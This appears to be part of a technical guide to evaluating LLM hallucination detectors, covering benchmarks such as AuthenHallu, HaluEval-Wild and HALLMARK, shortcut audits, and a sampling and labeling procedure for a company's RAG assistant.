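| Detector | Human labels | Judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, three examples | 0.692 | 0.929 |
| Judge, optimized prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 |
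| SelfCheckGPT, Claude | 0.675 | 0.763 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.663 | 0.708 |

The four detectors score within 0.03 of each other on human labels, but the two judges lead by at least 0.15 on the judge's labels. A team that used the judge's labels to save money would conclude that judges were far better than the alternatives, when the result mostly reflects how similar they are to the judge that did the labeling.

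### Questions from real users

People who use a company's assistant may ask different questions from those in TRIVIA+. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) introduced AuthenHallu, which was built from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and chat models from April to August 2023. The researchers labeled 400 dialogues, each with two questions and two responses, and found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 responses (31.4%).

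Ren and colleagues kept only English dialogues with exactly two exchanges, and removed unsafe conversations and very long or short questions. They also removed topics dominated by stories or code, which are hard to judge objectively. They then grouped the roughly 25,600 remaining dialogues by topic and chose those closest to the center of each group. This favors typical questions, and a chat model may well make more errors on unusual ones. With dialogues selected this way, the results aren't an estimate of how often chat models hallucinate in general.

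AuthenHallu's labels also depend on a broad definition of hallucination. One user asked how to make amphetamines, and the model described the drug instead. AuthenHallu counts this as a hallucination because the response conflicts with the request, though many people would call it an evasion. About a third of the 251 hallucinations are responses that conflict with the request. Three people labeled half of the dialogues, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.59, and one person labeled the other half.

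These chat models had no retrieved documents, so a detector has to rely on its own knowledge. Ren and colleagues tested six language models as judges. The best, Qwen3-32B, had an F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.48 for flagging everything. That score doesn't measure how well the same model would check an answer against a passage.

For *HaluEval-Wild*, Zhu, Yang and Sun (2024) also used real questions but chose hard ones. They started with about 100,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT and looked for replies with phrases such as "I'm sorry, but", which often indicate a difficult request. They trained a classifier to find similar requests and used GPT-4 to sort the results into five types, including complex reasoning and confused questions. After checking the types by hand, they kept only questions on which Alpaca, a weak open model, hallucinated. The final set has 500 questions, 100 of each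 type.

Alpaca's hallucination rate of 99.2% on this set therefore mostly results from how the questions were selected. GPT-4 Turbo's rate of 18.6% is for questions that Alpaca failed, so its rate on everyday questions could be much lower. GPT-4 judged the responses using reference answers that it had written with the help of a search engine. Experts checked 20 of these reference answers and found a hallucination in one.

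| | TRIVIA+ | AuthenHallu | HaluEval-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | Existing datasets | Chat users in 2023 | ChatGPT users |
| Passages to check against | Yes | No | No |
| Main selection | Answers unlike the reference | Typical short English dialogues | Questions that defeated Alpaca |
| Labels | Several people per sentence | One or three people | GPT-4 |
| Share hallucinated | 35% | 31% | 19% to 99%, depending on the model |

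Privacy also limits the use of real conversations. Ren and colleagues dropped every dialogue with redacted text, such as personal names, and Zhu and colleagues removed anything that could identify someone. A company assistant may answer many questions about particular customers or employees, and public benchmarks will contain few such questions.

The models that produced the natural errors also go out of date. A team can partly fix this by having a current model answer the same questions, but then it has to pay to have the new answers labeled.

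### Repairing synthetic errors

One model can write both the true and the false answers, as in *HalluGuard*, so that authorship doesn't reveal the label. The company could take a correct answer from its assistant and ask the assistant's model to rewrite it twice, once with every fact unchanged and once with one fact altered. The model may still add small differences in wording when it alters a fact, so the team has to check for them.

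Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, tried to make false replies match the style of true ones. A language model read batches of true replies from a dialogue dataset, listed features such as tone and length, and merged the lists into a short set of guidelines. The prompt for the model that wrote the false replies included these guidelines and a description of an error pattern to follow. A judge then picked the false reply that best combined error and plausibility.

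By the paper's combined measure of meaning and vocabulary, the false replies were closer to the true ones than replies written with HaluEval's method were (0.256 versus 0.362 on one dataset). But style alignment made them only slightly harder to detect, lowering detectors' average F1 from 0.917 to 0.908. Removing the error patterns had a larger effect, raising F1 to 0.973.

The evidence that alignment produces better training data is mixed. When Xie and colleagues tested detectors on false replies from models not used in training, F1 was 0.846 with alignment and 0.867 without it. On other dialogue tasks, alignment raised F1 from 0.824 to 0.867. Each dataset has three false replies for every true one. If the test sets had the same mix and F1 measured detection of the false replies, a detector that flagged every reply would score 0.857, about the same as several of these detectors.

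Xie and colleagues didn't test on natural errors, so their study can't show that style alignment helps with them. They warn that the scores may not match performance in production. Authorship is also still tied to the label in their study, because the true replies come from the dialogue datasets.

Their results support varying the error patterns. On one dataset, a detector's F1 for replies that confuse people or things was 0.858, but it fell to 0.451 when the training data didn't include that pattern. When false replies from several models were combined, the drop was smaller, from 0.829 to 0.762.

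Synthetic errors can also cover types that are rare among natural errors. In *DetailVerifyBench* (2026), a benchmark of errors in long image captions, the natural set has eight errors about the scene and one about the camera, while the synthetic set has 86 and 92. Teams can use the synthetic set to test detectors on these rare types, but an average over that set gives them far more weight than they have in practice. A team can report a separate score for each type, or weight the types by how often they occur in its own logs.

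For answer length, it is better to match the relationship between length and error in the team's own logs than to remove length as a cue. The simplest way to remove it is to pair each false answer with a true one of about the same length and discard the rest. But that could make the test less realistic, because *The Illusion of Progress* found that length also predicts natural errors to some extent.

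Benchmark builders also have to verify the labels. *HALLMARK*, by Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), is a benchmark of 2,526 real and false bibliography entries for testing citation checkers. GPT-5.1 wrote some of the false entries, and a filter removed about 12% of its output for matching real papers too closely. A later audit of one part of the benchmark still found that 23 of 113 model-written entries described real papers, compared with 4 of 414 entries that a program had made by altering real citations.

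### Auditing a benchmark

The simplest audit is a length cutoff, like the one that was 93.3% accurate on HaluEval. A classifier that sees only the words of the answer can pick up other cues. Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, trained one on HaluBench and got an AUROC of 0.84, so they filtered the benchmark before using it. Hussain and Kantarcioglu suggest distrusting any detector whose AUROC is within 0.05 of a text-only baseline. This is a reasonable warning sign if the baseline sees only the answer, but a good detector could match the baseline without using the same cues.

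Another audit is to remove the source text from the detector's input. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) trained DeBERTa on HaluEval and tested it with and without the source text. For summaries, F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.73 without the source. For question answering, it fell only from 0.97 to 0.96, so the detector barely used the passage. The paper suggests that the false answers contain implausible names or numbers, but it doesn't rule out that the detector relies on answer length, which alone identifies false answers nearly as well.

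The drop for summaries is harder to interpret. The detector was trained on examples that included a source, so it may have done worse without one partly because the input differed from its training examples. Training a second detector without the source, as Obeysekara and Jayatilleke did, avoids this problem.

*HALLMARK* includes one of the more thorough audits. Kim and colleagues gave a simple classifier eight features of each entry, such as the number of authors, the length of the title and whether there was a DOI, a standard identifier for publications. The classifier was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 54.2% for always guessing the more common label. The 4.6-point gain was just below the five points they had set as the threshold for an exploitable shortcut. The test rules out a strong cue in these eight features, but a classifier that read the titles might find other cues.

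Kim and colleagues also compared real and synthetic false citations on title length, number of authors and year. For six of nine error types, they found no significant difference using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. But each type had only about five to 20 real entries, and with 10 real entries and 30 synthetic ones, the gap has to be roughly 50 percentage points to be significant. For example, if 20% of the synthetic titles were shorter than 60 characters, about 70% of the real ones would have to be that short for the difference to be significant. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is too small to show that the two sets are equivalent.

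The difference was much larger in the number of wrong fields per entry. Among real-world false citations, 79% had more than one wrong field, compared with 13% of those made by altering a genuine citation. The paper's own rule-based checker caught all of the entries with several wrong fields but only 75% of those with one, so the synthetic errors here were probably harder to detect than the real ones.

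Kim and colleagues also tested the checkers on citations that ChatGPT had written in short literature reviews on 42 topics, and some performed very differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 50% of the false citations in the main benchmark but 29% of those from ChatGPT. GPT-5.1 with a lookup tool wrongly flagged 47% of the valid citations in the main benchmark but 4.5% of those from ChatGPT, possibly because the latter were journal articles that databases cover well. The two sets differed in subject as well as in the origin of their errors, so the comparison can't separate the effects of each. It still shows that the correct items in a benchmark need to be realistic too.

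### A procedure for a team with a RAG system

The company with the staff assistant can avoid many of these problems by using its own logs. It should draw a random sample of answers from a recent period in which the model and the search didn't change, and save each answer with its question and the passages the search returned. Choosing answers that users complained about would find more errors, but would miss the ones convincing enough to fool people. To protect privacy, the company can replace each real name with its own invented name, used consistently in the question, passages and answer.

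If 5% of answers are hallucinated, the team needs to label an average of

$$n=\frac{50}{0.05}=1{,}000$$

answers to find 50 errors. But a sample of 1,000 has nearly a one-in-two chance of containing fewer than 50. For a 95% chance of at least 50, the team needs about 1,250. If the true prevalence is 1%, finding 50 errors takes about 5,000 answers on average.

For *DetailVerifyBench*, an annotation company charged 17 yuan for each long caption with hallucinations and 12 yuan for each accurate one. At those prices, annotating 1,000 answers, 50 of them with errors, would cost 12,250 yuan, or 245 yuan for each answer with an error. Answers with long passages could cost considerably more.

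A team can reduce the labeling needed by labeling a larger share of the suspicious answers and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose an existing detector flags 2,000 of 10,000 logged answers. The team labels 500 flagged answers and finds 45 errors, then labels 500 of the others and finds five. Applying each error rate to its whole group gives an estimated 180 errors among the flagged answers and 80 among the rest, for a prevalence of 2.6%. Without the correction, prevalence would appear to be 5%, and the detector would appear to catch 90% of errors (45 of 50) instead of about 69% (180 of 260).

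Before labeling, the team has to decide what counts as an error. For example, the TRIVIA+ guidelines discuss an answer that calls Pete Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar when the article mentions only his name. The title is correct, but annotators had to mark the sentence as "not mentioned". A company might prefer to record such cases separately, along with answers that faithfully repeat an outdated document.

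Two people should label each answer independently, with a third to settle disagreements. None of them should see any detector's output, and the annotators of authentic reviews in *HalluPeer* didn't either. A label for the whole answer is enough to compare most detectors, and it is much more reliable than marking the exact words. When Belikova and Rykov compared one annotator's marked passages with those most of the other annotators had marked, the F1 for exact matches was only 0.29.

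When errors are rare, annotators' false alarms can substantially inflate the error count. If annotators wrongly reject 2% of the 950 correct answers, they add 19 false errors to the 50 real ones. An expert should therefore recheck every answer labeled hallucinated, which is a small share of the total. The expert should also recheck a random sample of the other answers to estimate how many errors the annotators missed.

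With $k$ errors in $n$ answers and $\hat p=k/n$, the Wilson interval for the prevalence is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 50 errors in 1,000 answers, it runs from 3.8% to 6.5%. It applies to a simple random sample and doesn't account for wrong labels.

The same formula gives likely ranges for a detector's true and false positive rates. If the detector catches 40 of the 50 errors, its true positive rate is likely between 67% and 89%. If it also flags 95 of the 950 correct answers, its false positive rate is likely between 8% and 12%. The second range is much narrower because the sample has far more correct answers than errors.

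The team can then make a synthetic set from other logged answers that people have confirmed as correct, using paired rewrites by the assistant's model. It should run the length and answer-only audits on both this set and the natural sample, and the source-removal audit on the synthetic set only. Some predictability is normal, so the team should check whether it is much greater in the synthetic set than in the natural sample. It should also compare the number, type and size of the errors in each answer across the two sets, since the *HALLMARK* audit found its largest difference there.

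Finally, the team runs every candidate detector on both sets and compares the AUROCs. The figures below are invented to show how this might look:

| Detector | Synthetic set (rank) | Logged answers (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 (1) | 0.74 (4) |
| B | 0.90 (2) | 0.86 (1) |
| C | 0.88 (3) | 0.84 (2) |
| D | 0.81 (4) | 0.78 (3) |
| E | 0.70 (5) | 0.66 (5) |

The rank correlation is only 0.4 because detector A drops from first to fourth, while the other four keep the same order relative to each other. A may rely on a cue in the synthetic set, and the answer-only audit could help confirm this.

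With 50 natural errors, an AUROC of 0.86 has a margin of error of about 0.07, so the team can't tell whether B is better than C. To see how stable the ranking is, the team can repeatedly draw samples of 1,000 from the labeled answers, with replacement, and count how often each detector comes first. If the order of B and C keeps changing across these samples, a different order on the synthetic set isn't evidence that the synthetic set ranks them wrongly.

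Agreement between the two sets needs the same caution. Suppose a detector catches 80% of 50 natural errors and 80% of 500 synthetic ones. An equivalence test could show only that the true detection rates are within about 10 percentage points of each other. To narrow this to five points, the team would need more than 200 natural errors, which means labeling over 4,000 answers if 5% contain errors. It could reach that number by labeling some new answers each month, as long as it separates results from before and after any model change.
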